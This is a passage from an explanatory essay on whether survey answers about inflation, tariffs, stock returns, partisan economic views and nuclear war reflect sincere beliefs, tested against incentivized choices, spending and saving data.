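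Households made much bigger errors when inflation surged after the pandemic. In June 2021 the median forecast for the next year's inflation in the Michigan Survey of Consumers was 4.2 percent, but prices rose by 9.1 percent. In June 2022 the median forecast was 5.3 percent, and prices rose by 3.0 percent over the following year. People underestimated inflation when it was rising and overestimated it when it was falling, as they would if they based their forecasts partly on recent price rises.

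Inflation expectations are high again. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) reports that households expected inflation of 4.7 percent over the coming year, up from 3.4 percent in February, before the conflict with Iran began. The final October figure was also 4.7 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment falls, inflation expectations fly high* (2026). In September, the Michigan figure was 4.6 percent, while a separate survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found 3.9 percent, its highest since May 2023, according to Derby's *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026). The two surveys cover almost the same twelve months in the same country, so they can't both be exactly right.

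Nobody can score these forecasts until the autumn of 2027. A government shutdown stopped the collection of prices in October 2025, so there is no official twelve-month rate for October 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Researchers therefore lack the usual measure for scoring everyone who answered in October 2025, whereas a missing outcome for a personal event would affect only one respondent.

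For now, the forecasts can only be compared with the recent past. Prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026). They rose 22 percent over the five years to October, or about 4.1 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). An answer of 4.7 percent is therefore not far from what someone would say if they expected inflation to continue at about these rates. Someone fed up with high prices, or with the party in power, might give the same answer, and the figures alone don't distinguish between these people.

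### Choosing between investments

Armantier and colleagues tried to distinguish them by asking respondents to make ten choices between two investments that would pay out money a year later. Respondents made these choices after giving their forecasts and answering more than 30 other questions.

Investment A paid less the more prices rose. Over the ordinary range of inflation it paid

$550 − $50 × (inflation in percent)

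or $450 if inflation was 2 percent and $150 if it was 8. Investment B paid a fixed sum, which went from $100 in one question to $550 in another in steps of $50. For someone who expects 5 percent, A is worth about $300, so that person should take A when B pays $250 or less and B when it pays $350 or more. Someone who expects 8 percent should give up on A much sooner. Caution also matters, because A is a gamble and B is not. A person who dislikes risk should switch to B a little earlier than their forecast implies.

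About nine in ten of those who answered every question switched from A to B at most once as B's payment rose, so their choices could be consistent with some forecast. Among them, people who expected more inflation chose A less often. Those who never chose A had forecast inflation of 9.3 percent on average in the first survey and 10.2 percent in the second. The relationship held after Armantier and colleagues accounted for age, income, education and willingness to take risks.

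An average calculated from each person's percent chances predicted their choices about as well as their single forecast did. People whose percent chances were spread over a wider range of outcomes switched to B sooner, as cautious people should when A looks more uncertain. So at least some of the detail in the percent chances reflected what people believed.

The comparison over time is more convincing because it removes permanent differences between people, such as a tendency to give high numbers and play safe. Of the 502 people who made consistent choices in both surveys, 74 percent changed their forecast by at least half a point. Those who raised it generally chose A less often than before, and the correlation between changes in forecasts and changes in choices was −0.49. About one in five people didn't fit this pattern, for example because they expected more inflation but chose A more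 often.

Armantier and colleagues then checked whether people changed their choices by the right amount. They used each person's choices and percent chances in the first survey to estimate how much that person disliked risk. Assuming that dislike had stayed the same, they used the new percent chances to predict where the person would switch in the second survey. The prediction was exactly right for 41.2 percent of people, compared with 16 percent if people had chosen at random. It was within one step for 63.7 percent, compared with about a third for random choices, and within two steps for 78.8 percent, compared with about half.

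The people who broke the pattern tended to have poor numeracy and less education. Someone who got half the questions on the numeracy test right was 16 percent more likely to change their forecast and their choices inconsistently than someone who got them all right. People who broke the pattern may have misunderstood the investments, or their forecasts may never have reflected what they expected. People who took longer over the survey also broke the pattern more often. Some took more than ten days and may have changed their minds about inflation in that time.

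### What the money rules out

Suppose someone is angry about prices and forecasts 10 percent inflation while privately expecting 3 percent. They expect A to pay $400, so they should choose it whenever B pays less. If most high forecasts were like this, the people who made them would have chosen A about as often as everyone else. They chose it less often, which is strong evidence that they weren't only expressing an attitude.

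The incentive was weaker than a prize of up to $600 suggests, however. Only two respondents in each survey received any money from the experiment, for one randomly chosen question each. With nearly 700 people taking part, a choice that would cost the winner $50 cost a respondent about a cent and a half on average:

(2 / 688) × (1 / 10) × $50 ≈ $0.015

People didn't know how many others were taking part, and may have thought more about the $600 than about the odds. But nobody had to give up anything significant to stick to a number they didn't believe.

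Some respondents may also have chosen only to be consistent with the forecast they had already given. The instructions included a table of what A would pay at each inflation rate, so they could look up their forecast and switch at the matching sum. The 30 questions between the forecast and the choices made this less likely, and only 32 percent of people in the first survey and 41 percent in the second switched at the point this method predicts. Most of the others were more cautious or more daring than their forecast alone implied, and their reported willingness to take risks helped explain in which direction they differed.

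The payments also can't show where a belief came from. Someone whose anger about prices has convinced them that inflation will be 10 percent will choose B. Their answer reflects a real belief, though one distorted by their mood.

### Tariffs and spending plans

Outside an experiment, it is much harder to say what a person who expects inflation should do. They might buy a refrigerator now, before it costs more, or put off buying one because they expect to become poorer. If a survey includes both kinds of people, their opposite reactions can cancel out, and expectations will seem to have no effect on anyone.

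One way around this is to change some people's expectations at random and see whether their plans change too. Candia, Mitchell and Pfajfar (2026), in *The Causal Effects of Tariff Uncertainty on Consumers' Macroeconomic Expectations*, did this with 11,923 responses to an online survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland between October and December 2025. Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, had risen steeply that year. Respondents first gave percent chances for the average tariff rate that the government would be aiming to collect in a year's time. The median expectation was 31 percent, when the target was 18. The survey software then assigned each of them at random to a control group or to one of four groups that read a fact about trade:

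- the government's target rate was 18.0 percent, but it was collecting only about 11.5 percent;
- rates started at 10 percent and rose as high as 100 percent on some goods;
- imported goods made up about 9 percent of consumer spending;
- rates on some goods were as high as 100 percent.

Reading the target rate had the largest effect on the tariff rate people expected, moving them 38 percent of the way toward that figure. Reading the range from 10 to 100 percent had the largest effect on how uncertain they were. Candia and colleagues could therefore separate expected tariffs from uncertainty, which is difficult in ordinary data because people who expect high tariffs also tend to be less sure of the rate.

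Respondents then said whether they planned to buy a home, a car or another expensive durable item in the next year. In the control group, about 42 percent did. Expecting a tariff rate one percentage point higher raised the chance of planning such a purchase by 0.80 percentage points, presumably because people wanted to buy before prices went up. Being 1 percent more uncertain lowered it by 0.23 points, which is consistent with uncertain people holding on to their money.

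General alarm about the economy doesn't explain this well. Alarm should make people less willing to buy a car, but expecting higher tariffs made them more willing once uncertainty was held constant.

Candia and colleagues also compared people's existing beliefs and plans without using the random assignment. This analysis found no effect of either the expected tariff or uncertainty on plans to buy homes, cars or durable goods as a whole. For other big items, both effects had the opposite sign from the experiment. A researcher with only the ordinary survey could have wrongly concluded that people's answers about tariffs are unrelated to what they intend to buy. This should also make us slower to dismiss people's answers about survival because they had only weak links to saving and annuities.

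Caution is warranted because respondents reported plans, some of which they will not have carried out, and because their beliefs seem badly out of proportion. Expecting tariffs to be one percentage point higher made people expect inflation to be 0.9 points higher. If imports are 9 percent of spending and sellers pass on the whole tax, an extra point of tariffs should raise prices by roughly 0.09 percent, about a tenth of what people expected.

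Reading a large number may lead people to give larger numbers afterwards, but that can't be the whole explanation. Expectations of economic growth and unemployment also rose with expected tariffs, an odd combination because unemployment usually falls when growth is strong. But before reading anything, about two-thirds of respondents had already said that tariffs would raise growth, and three-quarters that they would raise unemployment, so many people apparently do hold both views.

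Candia and colleagues also summarize other randomized experiments that looked at spending. Coibion and colleagues found that Dutch households spent less on durable goods when information raised their inflation expectations, because they became less optimistic about what their income would buy. Georgarakos and colleagues found in a European survey that greater uncertainty about inflation led people to spend less on durables, move toward safer investments and look for work more. The Dutch result goes in the opposite direction from the tariff result, but both make sense because a tariff makes particular goods more expensive later, which is a reason to buy them early, while general inflation can make a household feel poorer. Changing the expectation changed the behavior, regardless of the direction, and this counts in favor of the belief view.

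### Stock prices

Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study also ask for the percent chance that shares in large American companies will be worth more in a year. This outcome too is the same for everyone, and anybody can look up how often share prices have risen in the past. In his 2009 review, Michael Hurd reported that people still gave widely varying answers, although none of them had private information. He suggested that people differ greatly in what information they come across and how they process it.

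The average answer was also well below the share of past years in which stocks had gained. History is an imperfect standard, because the next decade may be worse than the last century. Still, the gap fits John Cochrane's conjecture that people asked about investments give painful outcomes too much weight.

Ignorance could produce the same gap. A large share of the answers to this question are 50, and most people who say 50 about stocks choose "unsure" when an interviewer follows up. In an invented example, 60 people in 100 know that stocks usually rise and say 70, while the other 40 have no idea and say 50. The average is 62, even though nobody is afraid. Saying 50 when unsure makes teenagers seem to overestimate their chance of dying young, and it would make investors seem to underestimate the chance that stocks will rise, because 50 is too high for a rare event and too low for a likely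 one.

Here too, asking about a rare and welcome event, such as a gain of 30 percent in a year, would help separate the two explanations.

Hurd thought the low answers might help explain why so many households own no stocks. In *Expected Equity Returns and Portfolio Choice* (2007), Dominitz and Manski had already found that older Americans who thought a gain more likely were also more likely to own stocks. But owning stocks could also raise people's expectations, since owners have more reason to learn how stocks usually perform.

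Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues provide better evidence in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021). They surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard and matched the answers to the clients' accounts, so they did not rely on self-reported holdings. Investors who expected stock returns to be one percentage point higher over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks.

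That is far less than the standard theory predicts. In its simplest form,

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If returns have a standard deviation of 20 percent (a variance of 0.04) and an investor has a risk aversion of 4, a fairly ordinary value, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 1 / (4 × 0.04), or about 6 points. The actual increase was smaller, probably in part because of random error in the answers. Inattention seems to matter too, because the link between expected returns and stock holdings was stronger among investors who paid more attention to their accounts and traded more often. Changes in investors' expectations did not predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, they tended to buy stocks if they had become more optimistic and sell them if they had become more pessimistic.

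## Telling beliefs from partisan expression

Party loyalty is easier to study than worry or disapproval because a presidential election changes the party in power on a known date without immediately changing the economy much. If the expectations of the two parties' supporters move sharply in opposite directions that week, economic news is unlikely to be the reason.

Party affects what Americans tell surveys, even about the past. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada working paper, cite earlier findings that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say inflation had risen under Ronald Reagan, although it fell from 10.3 percent in 1981 to 4.1 percent in 1988. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it became a surplus. Some of these people presumably misremembered,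 while others may have known better but not wanted to give the other party credit.

### What people say and what they spend

The election test measures how much each party's supporters change their answer after an election, then takes the difference between the two changes. In an invented example, the winning party's supporters put the chance of higher unemployment at 40 percent before the election and 33 percent afterwards, while the losing party's supporters go from 32 percent to 37. The winners' answer falls by 7 points and the losers' rises by 5, so the difference is 12 points. A bad jobs report that worried everybody equally would not affect this figure.

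Researchers then make the same calculation for spending. If the 12 points reflect a real change in what people expect, and people who fear unemployment spend less, the winners' spending should rise relative to the losers'.

By itself, the flip in expectations is weak evidence of whether people believe what they say. A Republican who sincerely thinks Republican presidents run the economy better should also become more hopeful when one wins. Spending is a better test of belief because few people would change what they buy just to make a point.

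Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023) ran this test in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*. Expectations shifted a lot along party lines after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but the researchers found no effect on household spending in administrative data. In an earlier paper, *Government Economic Policy Sentiments and Consumption*, they compared counties. When the president's party lost, optimism about government economic policy dropped abruptly in counties that leaned toward that party, relative to other counties. The estimated effect on spending was very small.

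This is probably the best evidence in economics for the expressive view, since we would expect it if partisans changed what they said but not what they thought. But it could also happen because people sincerely expect the country to do worse without expecting to become poorer themselves, or because opposite reactions cancel out, as they can when people expect higher prices.

### Studies in which spending followed party

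Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber had reported the opposite result in 2009. Using quarterly taxable sales, they found that spending after a presidential election depended on a county's politics. McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalyzed their data and found that the relationship disappeared when she left out Texas in 1996. She also found no effect in data she collected on the next two presidential elections. The 2009 result is therefore weak evidence that partisans act on what they say.

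*Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption* (Kamdar and Ray, 2024) uses better data. It matches records from roughly 60,000 households, which scan their purchases of food and other everyday goods, to voting results in about 17,000 zip codes. In the weeks after the 2016 election, spending rose by about 0.05 percent for each extra percentage point in Donald Trump's margin over Hillary Clinton. Spending in a zip code that Trump won by 50 points therefore rose by about 5 percent relative to one that Clinton won by 50. The pattern did not appear in the same weeks of 2014, 2015 or 2017, so holiday shopping does not explain it.

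The estimate is imprecise and seems too large. A zip code where everyone voted for Trump is 200 points away from one where everyone voted for Clinton, so if voters' own reactions account for the whole estimate, Trump voters' spending must have risen by about 10 percent relative to Clinton voters' spending. That is at least as large as the cut in food spending that Hendren found after a job loss, and it is hard to believe that an election affected ordinary shopping so strongly. Some of the increase may also have come from good spirits rather than from a forecast, since people might spend more to celebrate a win.

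For 2020, Kamdar and Ray could match spending to each household's own party. Republicans' spending fell relative to Democrats' after Joe Biden won. The effect was weaker and harder to interpret, because the two groups' spending had already diverged in March, when COVID-19 arrived.

Several things could explain why Kamdar and Ray found an effect and Mian and colleagues did not. Counties mix people of both parties, so county averages can hide differences between neighborhoods. Orange County in California, for example, voted for Clinton by 8.6 points but contained zip codes that voted strongly for Trump. A brief effect would also be easy to miss in annual spending. If a household spends 2 percent more for seven weeks and then goes back to normal, its spending for the year rises by less than 0.3 percent. Finally, people can buy more groceries immediately, while a decision to replace the car may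 take months.

Party seems to matter more for financial decisions. Koh and colleagues cite research in which partisan differences in beliefs carried over into stock investments. Kamdar and Ray mention studies in which bankers made cheaper loans, and credit analysts gave higher ratings, when their own party held the White House. Misjudging the economy can cost these professionals or their employers a lot of money, so at least some partisan optimism is apparently real enough to act on.

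### The national economy and one's own job

Spending barely follows party. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a purchase such as a sofa depends mostly on whether the buyer's own paycheck will continue, whereas buying stocks is a bet on the national economy. They studied the twelve presidential elections from 1980 to 2024, using the Michigan survey and, for recent years, the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. The table shows how much expectations changed after the last three elections among people whose party had won, relative to people whose party had lost.

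| Election | Winning party | Chance that national unemployment will rise (points) | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Republican | −7.4 | −0.4 |
| 2020 | Democratic | −7.7 | −1.3 |
| 2024 | Republican | −11.2 | −1.4 |

People's stated chance of losing their own job hardly changed. The only detectable shift came after the 2024 election, and it was significant only at the 10 percent level. The two parties' expectations of income in dollars also moved together. Their expectations of income after inflation flipped, mainly because their inflation forecasts had flipped.

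Koh and colleagues then put these changes into a standard model of how households save against unemployment. In the model, spending would have changed much more than it did if households had treated their new view of national unemployment as a change in their own risk. People's stated chances of losing their own jobs had moved much less, and with those smaller changes the model predicted modest changes in spending, close to what households reported.

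One weakness of the study is that most respondents never reported their party. Koh and colleagues guessed it from age, education, region and similar facts, using the profiles of actual voters in each election. Where they could check the guesses, only 56.7 percent were right. Wrong guesses mix the parties together and shrink every gap between them. If 75 percent of the guesses for each party were right, a real gap of 10 points would look like 5. This affects national and personal questions alike, so it can't explain why only the national answers flipped so clearly. But it could hide a small flip in people's expectations about their own jobs, or in their spending.

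Even partisans who sincerely change their national forecasts should barely change their answers about their own jobs. Suppose a worker puts their chance of losing their job at 12 percent if national unemployment stays the same and 18 percent if it rises. If they lower their probability that it will rise by 11 points, their overall chance of losing their job should fall by 0.11 × 6, or about 0.7 points. Answers about job loss vary so much that a survey would struggle to detect this change. The stable personal answers therefore don't show that the national ones were insincere.

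Kamdar and Ray's results seem to contradict the claim that party affects only national expectations, but people's answers about their own finances are evidently less tied to their general outlook than their answers about the country. A single scale from pessimism to optimism summarized most of the variation in answers to eleven questions about the country and people's own finances. A person's position on that scale usually changed little over six months, except when the White House changed parties, after which many optimists became pessimists and many pessimists became optimists. If one outlook governs all the answers, personal expectations should flip too. However, a scale built from the personal questions alone had a correlation of only 0.69 with the full scale, compared with 0.92 for one built from the national questions.

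The two studies also disagree about how much party matters. Koh and colleagues conclude that it accounts for no more than 10 percent of the disagreement about the national economy, and that differences in personal expectations account for more. Kamdar and Ray find that in recent years party alone explains about a third of the variation in general optimism, up from about a tenth in the mid-2000s. Part of the difference is probably because Kamdar and Ray had people's own statements of their party, while Koh and colleagues had to guess it, although they tried to allow for wrong guesses in their model.

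These findings make it risky to assume that people who accurately predict events in their own lives can also predict shared events. People have less private information about the country than about their own jobs, and mistakes about the country hurt them less. A worker who wrongly thinks their job is safe may take on a mortgage they can't pay, while one who wrongly thinks national unemployment will fall usually loses nothing. Partisanship can therefore influence answers about the country more easily, whether people believe those answers or only say them.

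Party can influence answers this way only if people connect the question with their side. That connection is obvious for questions about the economy under a new president, but it may be weak or missing for other events that affect everyone, including human extinction.

### The party gap in inflation forecasts

Inflation forecasts flipped especially sharply around the 2024 election. The first three rows of the table are medians from the Michigan survey, as reported in *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations* (Farhart and Struby, 2025). The last two are averages among participants paid a flat fee in an online experiment from *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026).

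| Survey | Democrats' forecast (%) | Republicans' forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, November 2022 | 3 | 6 |
| Michigan, November 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Michigan, December 2024 | 5 | 0 |
| Experiment, September 2024 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Experiment, March 2025 | 11.6 | −2.1 |

The party averages in the experiment moved by 8 to 10 points in six months, but in opposite directions. If the two parties had equal numbers, their combined average would have risen only from 3.9 to 4.8 percent. Reporting only the combined average would have given readers a fairly sensible forecast, but one that didn't match either party's average.

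These changes did not come from people switching parties. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern questioned the same people in August 2024 and again a few weeks after the election (*Partisan Bias in Inflation Expectations*, 2025). Democrats raised their average forecast by 2.7 points, while Republicans lowered theirs by 4.9 points to −1.7 percent. Independents hardly changed theirs, so general economic news is an unlikely explanation.

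Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, found that Republicans' forecasts were about 6 points below Democrats' in early 2025. The gap was similar just before and just after the inauguration, so people did not wait to see what the new president would do.

People may still have been reacting to the policies they expected. Binder and colleagues asked respondents why they thought the election would raise or lower inflation. Of those who thought it would raise inflation, 42 percent mentioned tariffs, and people who were thinking of tariffs gave especially high forecasts. Tariffs raise prices, and sixteen Nobel-winning economists had warned before the election that Trump's plans could increase inflation. The Republican forecast of falling prices is harder to defend, although Trump had promised to bring prices down and some of his supporters may have believed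 him.

Many respondents, however, named Trump as the cause of higher or lower inflation without mentioning any policy. People can also think of a respectable reason after choosing a number, so someone who mentions tariffs may not have based their forecast on them.

A small piece of evidence about shopping fits sincere belief better than partisan expression. Koh and colleagues found that around the 2024 election, Democrats briefly became more likely than Republicans to say it was a good time to buy a car or durable household goods. This puzzled the researchers, because Democrats had just lost. It makes sense if Democrats expected tariffs to raise prices. In the Cleveland Fed experiment, people who expected higher tariffs were also more likely to plan a big purchase. Someone who only wanted to complain about Trump would have had more reason to say it was a bad time to buy.

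### Why the best informed differ most

Farhart and Struby found that the party gap on inflation was largest among people who knew most about politics, so ignorance doesn't easily explain it. They used answers from 1,000 American adults, most of them collected just before the 2024 election, when Biden was still president. Republicans' inflation forecasts for the coming year were on average 2.9 points higher than Democrats'. Republicans also put inflation over the past year 3.5 points higher, although the official figure was public (about 2.6 percent).

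Someone who sincerely thinks prices have been rising quickly has a reason to expect more of the same. In the simple forecasting rule that Farhart and Struby use,

forecast = w × long-run expectation + (1 − w) × ρ × perceived recent inflation

where w is the weight a person gives to their long-run expectation and ρ measures how far this year's inflation carries over into the next. Party does not appear in the rule, so once researchers know the other two answers, it should make no further difference. In fact, Republicans' forecasts were still 0.8 points higher after Farhart and Struby adjusted for those answers and for age, income and other characteristics.

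The 0.8 points may include some sincere belief, and some of the other 2.1 may be partisan expression. A Republican who expected Kamala Harris to win might sincerely have thought her policies would push up prices the next year, and that belief would be counted in the 0.8. The calculation also takes people at their word about past inflation, which some may have exaggerated too.

Farhart and Struby measured political knowledge with questions such as which party controlled the House of Representatives and what office John Roberts held. The least informed Democrats and Republicans made forecasts that were not statistically distinguishable. In one version of the analysis, each additional correct answer lowered Democrats' forecasts by about 0.23 points and Republicans' by about 0.05. Knowledge of economics seemed to narrow the gap between the parties and skill with numbers seemed to widen it, though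 these estimates are less certain.

Farhart and Struby think that people balance accuracy against loyalty to their party, and that politically informed people are better at recognizing which answer makes their side look good. For example, someone who doesn't know which party is in power can't use an inflation forecast to criticize it.

But informed people could also differ more even if everyone were sincere, because they know more about each candidate's plans and probably hear more commentary from their own side. Farhart and Struby found that recent television viewing explained only part of the gap. They also found, to their surprise, that political knowledge widened the gap most among people in the middle of the ideological range. If cheering for one's party were the whole explanation, knowledge should widen the gap most among committed liberals and conservatives.

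The survey's timing makes it hard to tell whether Republicans were deliberately exaggerating or had sincerely talked themselves into expecting high inflation. By the autumn of 2024, inflation had fallen a long way under a Democratic president. An informed Democrat could give a low forecast that was both reasonable and good for the party. For an informed Republican, the fall in inflation was a reason to give a low forecast and party loyalty was a reason to give a high one, which may be why knowledge made so little difference to Republicans' answers. Both explanations fit this result. A similar survey under Trump would be a useful comparison, because the loyal answer for each party would be reversed.

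### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers can try to separate expression from belief by paying for accurate forecasts, as Armantier and colleagues in effect did with their investment choices. Rholes and Wabitsch promised some respondents a fixed $4 a year later and offered others up to $10, depending on how close their forecast was to actual inflation. Paying for accuracy cut the gap between the two parties' forecasts by about 70 percent, and the remaining difference in averages was no longer statistically significant. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement in ordinary surveys is "cheap talk", meaning answers that people give because being wrong has no consequences for them.

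The political scientist Matthew Graham found a very different result, according to *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025). In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. Without payment, Republicans were more positive than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. Among people who could earn $2 for a correct answer, the gap was 0.38, and the drop from 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The offer of payment made people spend longer on the questions and look things up more often, so they seem to have been trying.

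The size of the reward may explain some of the disagreement. Graham's respondents earned their $2 only for a correct answer, while the other experiment could also pay for a fairly close forecast. The questions differed too. The next official figure is usually close to the last one, while a forecast for the whole of the next year leaves more room for answers like 12 percent or −2 percent, which a cautious person might abandon once money depended on them.

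A smaller gap when respondents are paid also doesn't prove that the unpaid ones were lying. Many people have no inflation forecast in mind until an interviewer asks for one. They may start from the first thing that occurs to them, such as their opinion of the president, and honestly report the number it suggests without considering much else. With $10 at stake, they may also think about their grocery bills. A 2019 review of the research, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, concludes that party differences in answers often do not reflect "sincere, considered" differences of belief, but that the causes are hard to identify.

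If Rholes and Wabitsch are right about the size of the effect, unpaid surveys greatly exaggerate how far Democrats and Republicans would disagree about inflation if they had a reason to be careful. But as with any scoring rule, researchers can reward accuracy only when the outcome will become known.

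## Testing answers about nuclear war and COVID-19

Economists can check whether people who expect a nuclear war save less money than people who don't. They can't pay respondents for accurate forecasts in the usual way, because a war might leave nobody to make or collect the payments. Respondents also can't judge the danger from experience, as workers can judge their risk of losing a job after watching colleagues lose theirs. COVID-19 was nearly as unfamiliar in March 2020, but the authorities soon published new figures every day, so researchers could compare people's answers with the evidence as well as with their behavior.

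### Why a threat of catastrophe should reduce saving

Saving for later makes less sense to people who may not live to spend the money. Economists usually assume that people value future spending a little less than present spending anyway. Suppose that each year counts for 97 percent as much as the year before. If there is also a yearly hazard h of a war that would kill them, spending t years from now has a weight of

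0.97^t × (1 − h)^t

compared with 1 for spending today. With no danger of war, spending in 30 years' time counts for 40 percent as much as spending now. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, it counts for 30 percent. A person who had no fear of war but valued each year at 96 percent of the one before would make the same choices. A yearly chance of catastrophe therefore works like a higher discount rate, the rate at which people mark down the future.

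Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, applied this reasoning to the United States. He added that a war would destroy buildings and machines, which makes investment less attractive even to people who expect to survive. Some people might save more instead, for example because they plan to retire earlier.

To see how large the effect should be, Slemrod divided life into two periods of about thirty years. People earn four-fifths of their lifetime income in the first period, and their savings double in value by the second. In the version of his model in which people respond most strongly to the danger,

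share of income saved = 1 − 1.25 / (1 + 0.75 × (1 − p))

where p is the chance of a war between the two periods. Someone who sees no danger saves 28.6 percent of their income. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent saves 27.0 percent, or 1.6 points less. If people strongly prefer to keep their spending steady over their lives, the same 5 percent lowers saving by only 0.4 points.

Unlike one's own death, a war that killed everyone would also kill one's children. Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate these two risks in *The Paradox of Doom*. If m is the yearly chance of one's own death and M is the yearly chance of human extinction, a selfish person discounts the future by about m + M, because either event ends their spending. A family whose births replace its deaths discounts the future only by M. If m is 2 percent and M is 1 percent, the selfish person discounts by about 3 percent a year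 and the family by 1 percent.

A parent who develops heart disease may therefore go on saving for the children, but one who expects extinction has nobody to save for. This could partly explain why people's answers about their own survival were so weakly linked to saving. Answers about nuclear war should be more strongly linked to it, if people believe their answers and care about their heirs. Growiec and Prettner point out that people who discount the future more heavily because of extinction also have less reason to pay for preventing it, so a reluctance to pay doesn't show that they think the danger is small.

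### Saving in twenty countries

In his 1982 paper, Slemrod measured the threat of war with the clock that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints to show how close its editors think the world is to nuclear disaster. Between 1948 and 1979, a move in the clock from twelve minutes before midnight to two was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the American saving rate, which averaged 10.2 percent. But the clock doesn't measure what savers themselves thought. It also changed only eight times in those years, so other slow changes over the same period could explain the pattern.

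Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared the public's stated chances of a world war with the net private saving rate, which covers companies as well as households, in twenty mostly rich countries. Gallup had asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). Slemrod used the share of people with an opinion who thought the chance was at least 50-50. From 1981 to 1984, this share ranged from 18 percent in Greece to 55 percent in the United States. His main estimate accounted for income growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of state pensions and how many men over 65 still worked.

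| Version of the comparison | Change in saving rate if 10 more people in 100 expect war (points) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −4.1 |
| Without the other facts about each country | −2.5 |
| Without the United States | −4.3 |
| Larger countries given even more weight | −4.4 |
| All countries given equal weight | −2.2 (not statistically significant) |

Slemrod (1990) later published the comparison with nineteen countries and the same estimate of 4.1 points.

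The result holds without the United States, which had the most fear of war and nearly the lowest saving rate, but it depends on counting large countries more heavily than small ones. There are good statistical reasons to do so, but a handful of countries then largely determine the answer. Slemrod also reports that his results changed drastically when he used only the twelve countries from an earlier study of saving.

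Japan fits the theory less well in the averages Slemrod used for his calculations than in the 1986 figure he remarks on. In 1986, only 15 percent of Japanese respondents saw at least an even chance of war, and Slemrod notes that Japan had an exceptionally high saving rate. The averages, which cover earlier years and leave out people with no opinion, put the share at 38 percent. That is the sixth highest of the twenty countries, and Japan had the third highest saving rate.

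Countries also differ in many ways that the comparison left out, such as how easily people can borrow and how the tax system treats interest. Most Americans believed that a world war would be nuclear, but Slemrod warns that people surveyed in other countries may have understood the term differently.

Slemrod also counted everyone who chose 5 as expecting a war, though some of those 5s were probably uninformative, like the 50s in other surveys. If Americans were more willing than Greeks to give an opinion on something they knew nothing about, the American figure would be higher even if Americans were no more afraid of war. He got similar results when he used each country's average answer, but uninformative 5s would affect the average too.

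### Whether the effect is too large

Suppose ten people in a hundred come to expect a war and the other ninety don't change their minds. If the ten earn about as much as everyone else, they would have to cut their saving by 41 percent of their income for the saving rate to fall by 4.1 points. Most people don't save nearly that much.

Slemrod's model can just barely produce such a large cut. A person who sees a 50 percent chance of war in the next ten years, and expects the danger to continue at that level, would put the chance over thirty years at 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent. The formula then gives a saving rate of −14 percent, meaning the person should borrow to spend more than they earn. That is 43 points below the rate for someone who sees no danger. If ten people in a hundred went from seeing no danger to seeing this much, the overall rate would fall by 4.3 points.

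This requires people to respond as strongly as the model allows, to borrow freely, and to raise their estimate of the chance of war from zero to 50 percent. If they had started at 20 percent, the fall would be 2.4 points. The estimate of 4.1 is easier to believe if the other ninety people also become more worried without reaching 50 percent. Even so, it is near the maximum the theory allows, and some of it probably comes from other differences between countries.

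The American saving rate raises the opposite problem. More than half of Americans with an opinion saw at least an even chance of war within ten years, so by the same formula more than half should have been borrowing. Net private saving was low, at 9.6 percent, but far from negative. Many of these people evidently did not plan their finances around a 50 percent chance of war. Like the workers who gave high chances of losing their jobs, they may have felt some real concern without being willing to risk much on the number they gave.

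### Asking individual savers

A better test links each person's answer to their own saving, because everyone then lives under the same tax laws and nobody has to translate the question. Slemrod describes an early attempt from 1985, in which Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent relationship between fear of war and total saving in several advanced countries. But among Americans who saved at all, those who feared nuclear war more saved less. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, such evidence supported the theory but not conclusively, and nobody had yet designed a survey specifically to test it.

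*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. The Cold War was ending, and fear of war had fallen quickly. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans had told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent. By 1989, only 29 percent thought so.

People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also scored lower on two other measures, the change in their actual saving and how much they planned to save relative to what they currently saved. All three relationships were statistically significant after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

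These surveys are more convincing than the comparison of countries. The psychological controls matter because a generally anxious person might both expect a war and be bad at saving. The result on saving plans is also useful, since people who are short of money now can still intend to save more later. But people reported their own finances, and the controls remove only the anxiety that the surveys measured.

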